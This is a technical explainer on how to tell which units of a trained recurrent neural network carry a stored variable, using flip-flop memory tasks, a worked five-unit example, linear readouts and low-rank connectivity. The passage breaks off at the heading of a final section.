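# Which units of a trained recurrent network carry a variable: coding units, redundant units, and what silencing and stimulation can show

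## Recurrent networks and what it means for a unit to carry a variable

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their outputs back to one another, so its present state depends on earlier inputs. In a feedforward network, by contrast, a signal passes through only once, from input to output. Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks on the tasks they give to animals because they can inspect every connection and every unit's activity, which they cannot do in a mouse.

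A trained recurrent network often holds a variable, such as a remembered choice, in the joint activity of many units. Some of those units sustain the variable, some only reflect it, and some could take over if others failed. They may all look alike in recordings, and people say that all of them "carry" the variable. The word can therefore mean several different things, and an experiment can support one of those meanings without settling the others.

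### The network and its task

The activities of the units change over time according to

τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(W r + input)

Here r lists the activity of each unit. W is the table of connection weights, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength with which unit j drives unit i. The input comes from outside the network. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no activity can grow without limit. The term −r pulls every activity back towards zero, while the tanh term pulls it towards a level that depends on the unit's total drive. The time constant τ sets how quickly the activities change.

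Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, use a closely related form in which a unit's state is its incoming current rather than its output. Both forms give the same condition for a memory to be stable.

The flip-flop task, named after the electronic circuit that stores one bit, is a convenient test of memory. An input channel is usually silent but occasionally delivers a short pulse of +1 or −1. The network has to output the sign of the latest pulse until the next one arrives. With K independent channels, it has to store K separate bits, which have 2^K possible combinations. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the black box*, used a 3-bit version to show that one can work out how a trained network operates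 from the points where its activity changes slowly or not at all.

In the version that Dinc and colleagues use, each channel has a 5 per cent chance of a pulse at each time step, so pulses on one channel come 20 steps apart on average. Their simulation advances by half a time constant per step, so a unit with no drive loses half its activity at each step and has less than a millionth of it left after 20 steps. Anything that lasts from one pulse to the next must therefore be sustained by feedback through the connections.

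Activity that lasts in a recurrent network settles into an attractor, which Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a single stable point, to which the activity returns after a small push, like a ball in a bowl. Strong positive feedback generally sustains attractors by making up for the decay of each unit. A network with two stable points can store a bit. A pulse switches the bit by pushing the activity across the boundary between the two points, and the network stays in its new state after the pulse ends. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) finds this layout in networks trained on 2-bit and 3-bit flip-flops. Saddle points lie between the stable memory states, and pulses drive the activity from one memory to the next by way of these saddles.

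The task determines how many stable states a network must have, but not which units hold them. The 3-bit networks in *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) formed eight memory states at the corners of a cube. In four networks trained on the same task, the cube lay at different angles to the axes, each of which represents one unit. Researchers therefore have to determine what each unit contributes separately for every network. Networks are also usually large enough to contain many spare units. The 2-bit network of Dinc and colleagues had 100 units, whereas *From Redundancy to Minimality* obtained 2-bit memories with only four nonlinear units.

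A recurrent network can hold a memory without resting at an attractor. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to store one stimulus and combine it with a second. Of these, 703 kept the memory at a stable point. In another 534, activity moved slowly towards a stable point unrelated to the memory, and the remaining 287 used repeating cycles or a mixture of mechanisms. When the delay grew to five times its usual length, the networks with stable memory points were unaffected, but those with slowly moving activity had begun to lose the memory. In these slow networks, a unit may matter early in the delay and not late, so any claim about what it carries must specify a time. The flip-flop networks above keep their memories at stable points, which makes it simpler to determine what their units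 carry.

### Four claims about a unit

Saying that a unit carries a variable may mean only that the unit is tuned to it, i.e. that the unit's activity varies with the variable. Tuning can be shown by recording the unit while the variable takes different values. This shows that information about the variable reaches the unit, but not what, if anything, the unit sends back to the network.

It may also mean that an observer can decode the variable from the unit, predicting its value on a single occasion from the unit's activity at that moment. The usual tool is a linear readout, a weighted sum of activities whose weights the observer fits. Tuning and decodability usually coincide, but not always. A noisy unit's average activity may differ between the two memories and still predict the memory poorly on any one trial. If two units share their noise, each may predict the memory poorly while the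 difference between their activities predicts it very well. Dinc and colleagues, who decoded trial type from recordings of up to eight regions of mouse cortex, warn that being able to decode something from a brain region does not imply that the region communicates it, since the intermediate results of a computation may also correlate with the variable.

Observation is enough to test tuning and decoding, but testing necessity requires an intervention. A unit is necessary if the network no longer holds the bit when the unit is silenced, meaning that its output is set to zero or some other fixed value. This is a stronger claim than tuning or decoding, but it depends on which other units were intact at the time, and it doesn't show what the unit was doing. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, recall an old riddle: if removing a transistor makes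 a radio noisier, is the transistor's function to improve the signal-to-noise ratio? Similarly, a unit that supplied only a steady background drive could be necessary for a memory without being tuned to it.

The remaining claim is that the unit has influence, meaning that changing its activity changes the variable. To test this, the experimenter sets the unit's activity independently of whatever else the network is doing and checks whether the variable changes. Jazayeri and Afraz consider this independence essential, since only relations that involve the randomised quantity are causal. They imagine an experimenter who randomises the firing of neurons that project from one brain area to another. The experiment can show that these neurons affect the second area and that they affect behaviour. It does not show that the second area affects behaviour, even if that area's activity changed in response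 to the manipulation. Similarly, in a small network, changing the activity of a unit that sustains the variable will also change the activity of a unit that merely reflects it. This is no evidence that the second unit has any influence of its own.

Units can influence a variable to different degrees. Changing a unit's activity may shift the variable briefly before the attractor restores it, or may flip the bit permanently. A unit that is necessary for the variable also influences it, because silencing a unit is one way of changing its activity. But a unit can influence the variable without being necessary, if enough other units have the same effect.

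### A network of five units

Five units are enough to show how these claims come apart, and few enough to work out by hand. Call them A to E. The variable they hold is κ (kappa), a weighted sum of their activities:

κ = Σ n r

A unit's encoding weight n is how strongly its activity contributes to κ, and its embedding weight m is how strongly κ drives the unit. Both terms come from Dinc and colleagues, who built a general theory on them. Any unit with a non-zero encoding weight is called a coding unit. Units A, B, C and D have m = 1 and n = 0.9, so they are coding units. Unit E has m = 1 and n = 0, so it is a tuned-only unit, which means that κ drives it but it contributes nothing to κ.

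The connection from unit j to unit i has the weight m_i × n_j. Every row of W is then (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0), so all five units receive the same recurrent drive, and E sends nothing to any of them.

The drive that reaches unit i from the network is the sum of m_i n_j r_j over all units j. Since m_i is common to every term, it comes out of the sum, and m_i κ remains. The equation for a single unit becomes

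τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + tanh(m_i κ + input_i)

Multiply this by n_i and add up over the five units. The left-hand side turns into τ dκ/dt and the first term on the right into −κ:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + Σ n tanh(mκ + input)

Five equations have become one, and it contains no individual activity. (Dinc and colleagues derive the general version for any number of variables. They also divide the sum by the number of units, which a network of five can do without.)

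Between pulses the input is zero. All the m are 1 and the n add up to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so

τ dκ/dt = −κ + 3.6 tanh κ

Close to zero, tanh κ is almost equal to κ, so the right-hand side is about 2.6κ. A small positive κ grows, and a small negative one becomes more negative. Zero is therefore an unstable balance point, the ridge between the bowls. At κ = 1 the feedback is 3.6 × 0.762 = 2.74, which is greater than κ, so κ rises. At κ = 5 the feedback is only 3.60, so κ falls. In between, the two terms cancel where κ = 3.6 tanh κ. Substituting a first guess of 3.6 into the right side gives 3.6 × 0.9985 = 3.5946, and repeating the step doesn't change those four decimals. By symmetry, the other resting state is at −3.5946. Both are stable because the tanh is nearly flat there, so a small displacement of κ hardly alters the feedback, and the −κ term removes the displacement in about one time constant.

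This depends on the sum of n × m over the intact units. If the sum is 1 or less, the feedback is smaller than κ for every positive κ, because tanh κ is smaller than κ. Then κ decays to zero, and the bit is lost. (If the sum is only just below 1, the loss is slow: at 0.9, a small κ decays with a time constant of 10τ.) Two stable states exist only if the sum exceeds 1. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) describes the same transition in a related model. When the slope of the feedback passes 1, the single resting point becomes unstable and a stable point appears on each side of it, a change called a pitchfork bifurcation. Beiran and colleagues find the threshold in large networks with random weights, where the average of n × m replaces the sum.

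The rule requires every product n × m to be positive or zero, as in the example. Beiran and colleagues also construct a network from two populations, one of which has mostly negative products and saturates early. The network's total feedback near zero is below 1, but it still has two stable non-zero states.

At rest, each of the five units, including E, has the activity tanh(±3.5946) = ±0.9985. The equation for a unit's activity contains its embedding weight and κ, and both are the same for all five units. If the units all started alike and received the same input, no recording of this network, however long or clean, could distinguish E from the others.

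A recording also could not show how the 3.6 is spread over the units. If A had an encoding weight of 3.6 and all the others had zero, κ would obey the same equation and the five activities would be the same at every moment, but the memory would depend on A alone. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built a similar pair of linear networks, with different connections but the same values of every quantity on which activity and output depend. The two networks had the same activity and outputs, and adding noise to the input did not distinguish them. The difference in their connections showed only when the networks began to learn.

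For the original example, the four claims come out as follows.

| Claim | Unit A | Unit E |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: its activity follows κ | yes | yes |
| Decodable: its activity gives the sign of κ | yes | yes |
| Necessary: the memory fails without it | no | no |
| Influence: changing its activity changes κ | yes | no |

If an experimenter raises the activity of A by 0.1, κ immediately shifts by 0.09, which is small enough that the attractor soon pulls κ back. Raising the activity of E by the same amount does not shift κ.

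### Two meanings of "redundant"

Silencing A lowers the sum of n × m from 3.6 to 2.7, while silencing E leaves it at 3.6. The bit survives in both cases because the sum stays above 1, so both units could be called redundant, and the literature uses the word in both senses. Dinc and colleagues mean a unit like E, with an embedding weight and no encoding weight. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, means something closer to A. Lynn infers sparse networks of dependencies from recordings in several brain regions and species, and concludes that the neural code is highly redundant and therefore robust to perturbations. Engineers build this second kind of redundancy into aircraft. A unit that has it is called a backup unit here. It can sustain the variable when others are silenced, so silencing any one of them alone changes little.

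Silencing A alone and silencing E alone both leave the memory intact, but for opposite reasons. E never contributed anything, whereas A contributes as much as any unit in the network, and B, C and D contribute enough without it. Removing E and a hundred more units like it would therefore do no harm, but removing A, B, C and D together would destroy the memory, even though silencing any one of them alone does not.

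Whether a unit is spare or tuned-only depends on more than the unit itself. A is spare only while enough of B, C and D are working. E is tuned-only with respect to κ, and in a larger network it might have a non-zero encoding weight for some other variable. A tuned-only unit can still be useful. Dinc and colleagues suggest that one brain region may use such units to pass its results to another. If the five-unit network sent its output through E, silencing E would ruin the behaviour but leave the memory intact, and an experimenter who measured only behaviour would conclude that E had been storing the bit.

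### Which test answers which question

Recording comes first because it is the least demanding test. Tuning curves and linear readouts show whether a unit's activity follows the variable and how well that activity predicts it. They cannot distinguish unit A from unit E in the five-unit network, but the weights can when the connections are known, as in an artificial network, because they show which units feed the variable and which only receive it.

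Silencing tests whether the variable survives without a given unit or set of units. If it does, the silenced units may have been idle, or the others may have been able to do without them, perhaps by changing their own activity or influence. Silencing units jointly shows which combinations can be removed without losing the memory, and it raises the problem of how to assign credit among units that can replace one another. Brief pulses to chosen units test influence directly, by showing whether changing a unit's activity changes the variable and whether that change lasts after the pulse.

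These tests can disagree with the impression a recording gives, most sharply when a small signal drives the outcome and a large one follows the outcome. Brains are harder to interpret because the experimenter sees only some of the neurons and seldom knows how they are connected.

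## Tuning curves and linear readouts: what they show and what they miss

An experimenter records a trained network by running it on new input and storing every unit's activity and the variable's value at each time step. In the flip-flop task, the experimenter knows this value exactly because they generated the pulses.

A unit's tuning curve is its average activity at each value of the variable. A single bit gives two averages, and the gap between them, divided by the spread of the unit's activity around them, measures how well the unit is tuned. For networks like the five-unit one, Dinc and colleagues give the curve as tanh(m_i κ), which does not involve the encoding weight. When the network holds several variables, their terms add up inside the tanh, and one unit may be tuned to two or three bits at once. Averaging separately for each combination of bits (eight in the 3-bit task) is then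 safer than averaging for each bit alone.

### Fitting a linear readout and checking it

A linear readout estimates the variable as

ŷ = b + Σ w r

where w is the weight on each unit and b is a constant. The fit chooses both so that ŷ comes close to the true value y on a set of training trials. Units in a trained network overlap heavily in what they reflect, so many different sets of weights fit the training trials about equally well. Some of them have huge weights of opposite sign, which nearly cancel on the training data and amplify noise on anything new. Regularisation discourages such solutions by putting a cost on large weights. Ridge regression, a common form, minimises

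Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ w²

with the first sum over trials and the second over units. A larger λ gives smaller weights. The usual way to choose λ, which the methods guide *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* also follows, is cross-validation: fit the readout with several values of λ on one part of the training data and keep the value that best predicts the rest.

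The readout should be scored on held-out trials that were not used to choose the weights or λ. In a memory task, each trial has to be a whole interval between pulses. While the network rests at a stable point, its activity hardly changes from one time step to the next, so a random split of time steps would put near-copies of the same state in both the training and test sets. A readout that had only memorised its training data would then score well.

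Even held-out accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline comes from shuffled labels. The experimenter randomly reassigns the variable's values among the intervals and repeats the whole procedure many times to see what scores it produces by chance. Another baseline comes from random subsets of units. If a decoder can read the bit as well from five random units as from the full network, the information is widespread, and a high score for the ten best-tuned units doesn't show that they are special unless they beat random groups of ten. The size of the smallest subset that suffices for decoding also doesn't show how many units the memory needs. In the five-unit network, a decoder can read the bit perfectly from E alone, even though E does nothing to sustain it.

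A further control is to fit the readout to an untrained network, because it may do just as well there. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a feedforward network, and fitted a linear readout to recover the original numbers. With about 100 hidden units, the readout from an untrained network with random weights was nearly perfect, and did as well as the readout from a trained network. This is possible because a suitably weighted sum of many random nonlinear functions can approximate almost any smooth function. The networks did differ when the fit was reversed to predict the units' activity from the two numbers. The numbers explained 99 per cent of the variance in activity when training had penalised large weights, 78 per cent when it had not, and about 20 per cent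 in the random network.

Those networks were feedforward, so the finding applies most directly to input that a recurrent network has just received. An untrained recurrent network may well pass a decoding test immediately after a pulse. But if its connections are weak, the trace of the pulse will be gone twenty steps later, so decoding late in the interval is much better evidence that training has built a memory.

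### Why readout weights do not rank units

Even when a readout works, the size of a unit's weight can be a poor guide to the unit's importance, as the five-unit network shows. Suppose the readout has to predict the sign of κ, as +1 or −1. At rest all five activities are +0.9985 or all are −0.9985, so the estimate depends only on the sum of the five weights. For a given sum, the ridge penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so ridge regression gives E the same weight as A, B, C and D, about 0.2 if λ is small.

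Other penalties have the same problem. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to zero. Its penalty is the same for every way of dividing a positive total among the five units, so it could put everything on E. Recording noise can distort the weights further. If each unit's recording has independent noise, the best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variance. If E's noise variance were a fifth of the others', E would get five times the weight of A because its recording was less noisy, regardless of either unit's role in the memory.

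A unit can even get a large weight without being tuned at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case with two measured channels:

x1 = signal + noise
x2 = noise

The difference x1 − x2 is exactly the signal, so the best readout has weights (1, −1). The second channel contains no signal, but its weight is as large as the first channel's because subtracting it removes the noise. In another example from the same paper, the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although it correlates with the experimental condition at only 0.04. The first channel alone correlates at 0.83, and the best linear combination of the two at 0.92.

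Noise in this sense can be deterministic. In a 3-bit flip-flop network, one unit may follow both bits 1 and 2 while another follows only bit 2. A readout for bit 1 can subtract the second unit's activity from the first's. The second unit then has a large negative weight even though it has no tuning to bit 1 and the simulation has no random noise.

### Turning weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues also supply a correction. It converts the readout weights into an activation pattern, whose entries show how strongly each channel reflects the decoded variable. For a single readout the entry for unit i is

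a_i = Cov(r_i, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

that is, the covariance of the unit's activity with the readout's estimate, divided by the variance of the estimate. (With several readouts at once, the formula is A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹. Here W holds the weights, Σx is the covariance matrix of the activities and Σŝ that of the estimates.) In the two-channel case the estimate equals the signal. If signal and noise are independent, x1 covaries with the estimate exactly as much as the signal covaries with itself, and x2 does not covary with it, so the pattern is (1, 0).

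Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10 per cent of the measurement and a structured distractor 60 per cent. They compared the estimated layout of the signal across the channels with the true one. The raw weights of an unregularised classifier correlated with the true layout at 0.44. Regularisation raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but the weights still marked a region where the signal was absent. The correlations for the activation patterns were all between 0.96 and 0.99.

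The correction is now routine in work on human brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and uses only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as which condition gets which label. Faults in the readout also carry over to the pattern. If the readout doesn't remove all the noise, noisy channels show up in the pattern. If two variables tend to change together in the data, the pattern for one will include units that follow only the other. In a flip-flop experiment, independent random pulses on each input channel avoid this second problem.

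The correction in effect recovers each unit's tuning. For an ordinary least-squares readout, the corrected pattern is proportional to each unit's plain covariance with the variable, which can be computed without fitting a readout. In the simulations of Haufe and colleagues, the plain covariance did just as well. In the five-unit network, all five entries of the corrected pattern are therefore equal, so the correction still does not separate E from A, although E has no effect on the memory.

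Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what tuning and decoding together can show about causes. When the experimenter sets a variable at random, as with the flip-flop pulses, every unit tuned to it must be affected by it, directly or through other units. When the system itself produces the variable, as with a choice, a tuned unit may be a cause of it or may merely share a cause with it. If decoding shows that a tuned unit adds nothing to the prediction of the choice once all the other units are known, that unit is not a direct cause of the choice.

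This rule, applied to the five-unit network with the next value of κ in place of the choice, correctly rules out E as a cause. But it also rules out A, B, C and D, because each adds no information about that value once the others are known. The rule assumes that quantities are statistically independent only where the causal structure makes them so, and exact copies violate that assumption. If every unit had a little noise of its own, A's noise would feed into κ but E's would not, so the rule would rule out only E. A would still be only a possible cause, unless one could exclude an unrecorded influence on both A and κ.

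### Decoding trial type from mouse cortex

Linear readouts are more reliable for showing what information is available and in what form. A neuron that adds up its inputs can do roughly what a linear readout does, and Dinc and colleagues asked whether such a neuron would miss anything that a more elaborate decoder could extract. They reanalysed recordings from mice that saw one of two stimuli, waited briefly, and then either licked a spout or held back. The recordings covered up to eight regions of the cortex and captured 3,595 neurons on average (standard deviation 989). The mice completed about 1,300 correct trials over about five sessions.

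For each region and each phase of the trial, they trained two linear decoders (logistic regression and a linear discriminant) and two nonlinear ones (a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a quadratic discriminant, which can draw a curved boundary). Before decoding, they compressed the activity into a few dimensions, each a weighted sum over neurons. In every region and phase, accuracy stopped improving by about ten dimensions, often well before that. With only three dimensions, the linear decoders did slightly better, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. With more dimensions, the two kinds were nearly equal.

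This is good evidence that a weighted sum is enough to extract trial type from these regions. An earlier study of primary visual cortex, which Dinc and colleagues cite, suggests a reason. Activity there scatters around its average in much the same way for both stimuli, and in that case a straight boundary separates them as well as a curved one. But every recorded neuron can contribute to each of the ten dimensions, so the result doesn't limit how many neurons take part. Trial type is also a single bit that is easy to decode, and decoding might saturate quite differently for a variable with many values.

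### A variable that a linear readout misses

Some networks store information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Take a single quantity h that has to hold two bits, s1 and s2, each +1 or −1, and let h = s1 + 0.5 s2. The four combinations give four different values:

| s1 | s2 | h |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The sign of h gives s1. No single threshold on h gives s2, because s2 alternates as h increases, and the best linear readout gets three of the four cases right. But h still determines s2, since one can read s1 from the sign of h and subtract it from h, and the sign of the remainder is s2.

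Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a many-unit version of this scheme. They trained gated recurrent networks, in which gates control how much each unit changes at each step, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly. They stored each symbol along the same direction of activity wherever it occurred, and marked its position by the size of its contribution. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, feeds it back as the next input, uses that input to remove the symbol from memory, and moves on to the next largest.

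In the 64-unit networks, neither a linear readout nor a small nonlinear network that predicted all the symbols at once could recover the sequence from the stored activity. Decoders that predicted one symbol at a time, feeding back each answer, succeeded. An experimenter who had tried only the first two might have concluded that the activity didn't contain the sequence.

As well as decoding the stored symbols, Csordás and colleagues edited the stored activity to change one symbol into another, and checked whether the network then produced the altered sequence. In the 64-unit networks, edits that rescaled the symbol's direction to suit its position worked 87 per cent of the time, while edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never worked. The method was probably not at fault, because it did find such directions in equally small networks that did not feed their outputs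 back. In networks of 1,024 units, the position-specific edits worked every time. Larger networks apparently have room to give each position its own directions, and a linear readout is then adequate. The rescaling edits worked in the large networks too, 94 per cent of the time, so their success alone would not have shown which scheme a network used.

It is unclear how common such codes are. This one suits a memory that the network retrieves in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found it only in small networks of one type. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists it among several counterexamples to the idea that networks always represent features linearly, along with the circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models. A more flexible readout is a risky remedy because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns, if the readout can compute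 almost anything, a positive result may be due to the readout and not to the activity it was fitted to. A specific hypothesis about the code, tested with an edit, is more convincing than a flexible readout.

A linear readout is unlikely to miss the stored bits in a flip-flop network, at least where the network's output is a weighted sum of unit activities. Training would fail if a linear readout could not recover each bit. But training does not ensure this for variables that the network doesn't have to output. For example, if each unit follows just one bit, no weighted sum shows whether two stored bits agree, even though the activities contain that information.

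### Information that is present and information that is used

The opposite error is to assume that the system uses a variable because it is easy to decode. Dinc and colleagues warn against inferring communication from decoding, and they chose trial type as their variable partly for that reason. On correct trials, trial type matches both the stimulus and the response, so regions are likely to pass it to one another. With correct trials only, however, a decoder cannot separate activity that reflects the stimulus from activity that reflects the animal's decision.

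Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* that information about a stimulus helps an animal respond correctly only if neural activity encodes it and the rest of the brain reads it out. Activity that reflects the stimulus does not help if it has no effect on the choice. The animal's behavior can also change because of activity that does not depend on the stimulus, but this cannot make its responses more accurate.

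Activity can reflect both stimulus and choice and still contribute nothing to performance. For example, two neurons might both fire early after a green stimulus and late after a blue one, so that the sum of their firing times identifies the colour. But if the rest of the brain has no signal for when the stimulus appeared, it can detect only which neuron fired first. That depends on the difference between the two times, which is on average the same for both colours. An experimenter could decode the colour from these neurons, and to some extent the choice, even though the choice is unrelated to the colour.

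Average performance cannot reveal such a case. When the stimuli become harder to tell apart, decoding from the two neurons and the animal's behaviour both get worse, even if the animal relies on some third signal that is equally affected. Panzeri and colleagues therefore compare decoding and behaviour trial by trial. Their measure, intersection information, is in its simplest form the proportion of trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly. If the decoder is right on 80 per cent of trials and the animal on 75 per cent, both will be right on 60 per cent of trials by chance. A higher proportion means that the animal tends to err on the same trials as the decoder. The test needs errors, so it cannot be run on a data set of correct trials only.

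Even then, a neuron that the brain ignores will show intersection information if it is correlated with one that the brain reads out. Recording both may show which one is read out if each carries something that the other lacks, but it cannot if they are copies of each other. In the five-unit network, E would have exactly as much intersection information as A. Panzeri and colleagues conclude that experimenters have to change a signal to prove that it contributes to behaviour, because neural signals are often correlated and experimenters rarely record all of them.

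## Reading a unit's role from the weights

Units A and E of the five-unit network look alike in every recording, but their columns in the connection table differ. E's column contains only zeros because E sends nothing to any unit. In most trained networks, nearly every unit connects to nearly every other, and a strong connection may have nothing to do with the memory. To read a unit's role from the weights, one has to work out whether the signals it sends together change the latent variable.

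### From connections to latent variables

This is easiest when the connection table W has low rank, meaning that it is the sum of a few simple tables, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that combine such a structure with random connections, and showed that one can infer their dynamics directly from the connectivity. In the basic version that Dinc and colleagues use, there is no random part, and the connection from unit j to unit i is

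W_ij = Σ_p m_ip n_jp

The sum runs over the latent variables p, one for each bit in a flip-flop task. Unit i has an embedding weight m_ip for each variable, and unit j has an encoding weight n_jp. In a network of 100 units with two latent variables, 400 embedding and encoding weights determine all 10,000 connections.

The derivation for the five-unit network carries over, with one latent variable for each p:

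κ_p = Σ_j n_jp r_j

The other units affect unit i only through these variables:

τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + tanh(Σ_p m_ip κ_p + input_i)

The latent variables in turn obey

τ dκ_p/dt = −κ_p + Σ_i n_ip tanh(Σ_q m_iq κ_q + input_i)

These equations are closed because the only variables in them are the latent variables and the inputs. Given the weights, the inputs and the present values of κ, one can predict how κ will change without knowing the activity of any unit.

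Variables can also act on one another. Near zero, where tanh is almost linear, κ_q drives κ_p with a strength equal to the overlap Σ_i n_ip m_iq. In reviewing earlier work, *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that such overlaps are crucial to what a low-rank network computes. A variable's overlap with itself is the sum of n × m, which had to exceed 1 for the five-unit network to hold its bit. A network that stores several independent bits needs a large enough overlap of each bit with itself and, roughly speaking, small overlaps between different bits.

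### Why tuning cannot show the encoding weights

Suppose that the latent variables stay constant for a while and no input arrives, as happens between pulses. The tanh term in a unit's equation is then constant, and the unit's activity approaches it exponentially. After five time constants, less than 1 per cent of the initial gap is left. That is where the tuning curve comes from:

r_i = tanh(Σ_p m_ip κ_p)

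The encoding weights help determine where κ settles, but only through sums over all units, so they do not appear in any single unit's curve.

Tuning can also change drastically while the memory stays intact. Dinc and colleagues changed only the embedding weights of a trained 2-bit network, the largest of which were about 1 in size. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.8 altered the tuning of many units, but all four memory states survived as long as the changes were orthogonal to the encoding weights (Σ n × Δm = 0). Changes along the encoding weights destroyed all four states with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The results differ because orthogonal changes leave every overlap, or sum of n × m, as it was. In the five-unit network, one could raise A's embedding weight to 1.5 and lower B's to 0.5, and the sum would still be 3.6. E's embedding weight could take any value without changing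 the sum.

### Changes in activity that do not reach the variable

The closed equation also shows which disturbances a network ignores. Take two copies of a network with the same inputs and the same κ, but with activities that differ by some pattern Δr. The two can have the same κ only if the pattern is orthogonal to the encoding weights, so that Σ n × Δr = 0 for every latent variable. The tanh term is then identical in both copies, because it depends only on κ and the inputs. Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's leaves

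τ dΔr/dt = −Δr

The difference shrinks by a factor of e every time constant but keeps its direction. It therefore stays orthogonal to the encoding weights, so the two copies always have the same κ.

Raising E's activity leaves κ unchanged, and so does raising A by 0.1 while lowering B by 0.1. A and B are both coding units, but their contributions to κ cancel. A 100-unit network with two latent variables has 98 independent patterns of disturbance that leave both variables unchanged, even if every unit is a coding unit. Disturbing many coding units at once may therefore have little effect unless the disturbance matches their encoding weights.

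The result applies to changes in activity, but an input that looks orthogonal may not produce an orthogonal change. When the five-unit network rests at κ = 3.5946, its units are nearly saturated, so an input of +1 to A raises the level A's activity approaches by only 0.0013, while −1 to B lowers B's level by 0.0096. The two effects no longer cancel, and κ falls slightly.

### Finding the weights in a trained network

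Training usually produces a full-rank connection table, so the first step is to find a low-rank approximation. The standard method is singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of components, each the product of a column, a row and a number called the singular value. The column shows how strongly each unit receives that component, and the row shows how strongly each unit sends it. Keeping the R components with the largest singular values gives the rank-R table closest to the original.

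One component is enough to decompose the five-unit network's weights. Its column has five equal entries, and its row has four equal entries and a zero for E. That zero distinguishes E from A, which no readout could do.

A reduced network that resembles the original weight table may still fail at the task, so one has to run it to find out. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, tested reduced versions of 256-unit networks that had no recurrent connections before training. The error dropped to zero with two components on a 2-bit flip-flop task, with four on a task in which a context signal determined which of two noisy inputs mattered, and with six on a task that required comparing two pulses separated by a delay.

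The components left out are also worth testing. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), a network with 256 recurrent units learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network needed 32 recurrent components for perfect accuracy. When only the smaller components were kept, in both the recurrent and the other weight tables, accuracy fell to chance. The 32 components made up 89.4 per cent of the sum of the singular values. A cutoff based on size alone, such as the 99 per cent criterion in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), could have given a different number. Some tasks need far more components. The position-tracking networks in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) earned over 75 per cent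 of the rewards with five components, but needed at least 224 to earn over 99 per cent.

The components still have to be matched to the bits, because the factorisation is not unique. Replacing κ1 and κ2 by their sum and difference, and adjusting the embedding weights to compensate, leaves every connection unchanged. But a unit with encoding weights (1, 0), which contributed only to the first variable, now has weights (1, 1) and seems to contribute to both. To remove this ambiguity, Dinc and colleagues sampled 4,000 time points, used regression to find the combinations of latent variables that best predicted the network's outputs, and redefined the latent variables as those combinations, so that each one stood for a particular bit. In the five-unit network, if the output is +1 or −1, this gives A, B, C and D encoding weights of about 0.25 and E a weight of zero. All five embedding weights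 become 3.59, so each n × m is the same as before.

A unit with zero encoding weights for all variables still has zero weights after any such mixing. The alignment therefore doesn't affect whether a unit is a coding unit, but it can affect the unit's rank for a particular bit.

Ranking the units by the size of their encoding weights shows how far κ moves when each unit's activity changes by a fixed amount, not how much each unit helps to sustain the memory. Suppose the five-unit network had a sixth unit, F, with an encoding weight of 0.9 and an embedding weight of zero. F would not be tuned to κ between pulses, and silencing it then would have no effect. But any input it received would feed into κ, so F could load a new bit. The product n × tanh(mκ), evaluated at the resting state, measures how much a unit contributes to the feedback that sustains the memory. It is zero for both E and F.

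The size of an encoding weight also depends on how many units have the same role. Replacing A with two copies of itself, each with an encoding weight of 0.45, would leave the equation for κ unchanged. Dinc and colleagues expanded 100-unit networks to as many as 300,000 units this way, drawing new units from the existing set and scaling the encoding weights down in proportion. In such a network every encoding weight is tiny, and no single unit matters much. Beiran and colleagues likewise note that networks defined by the statistics of their weights automatically tolerate the loss of individual units. A unit may therefore rank low in the list only because it has many near-copies.

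### What training puts into flip-flop networks

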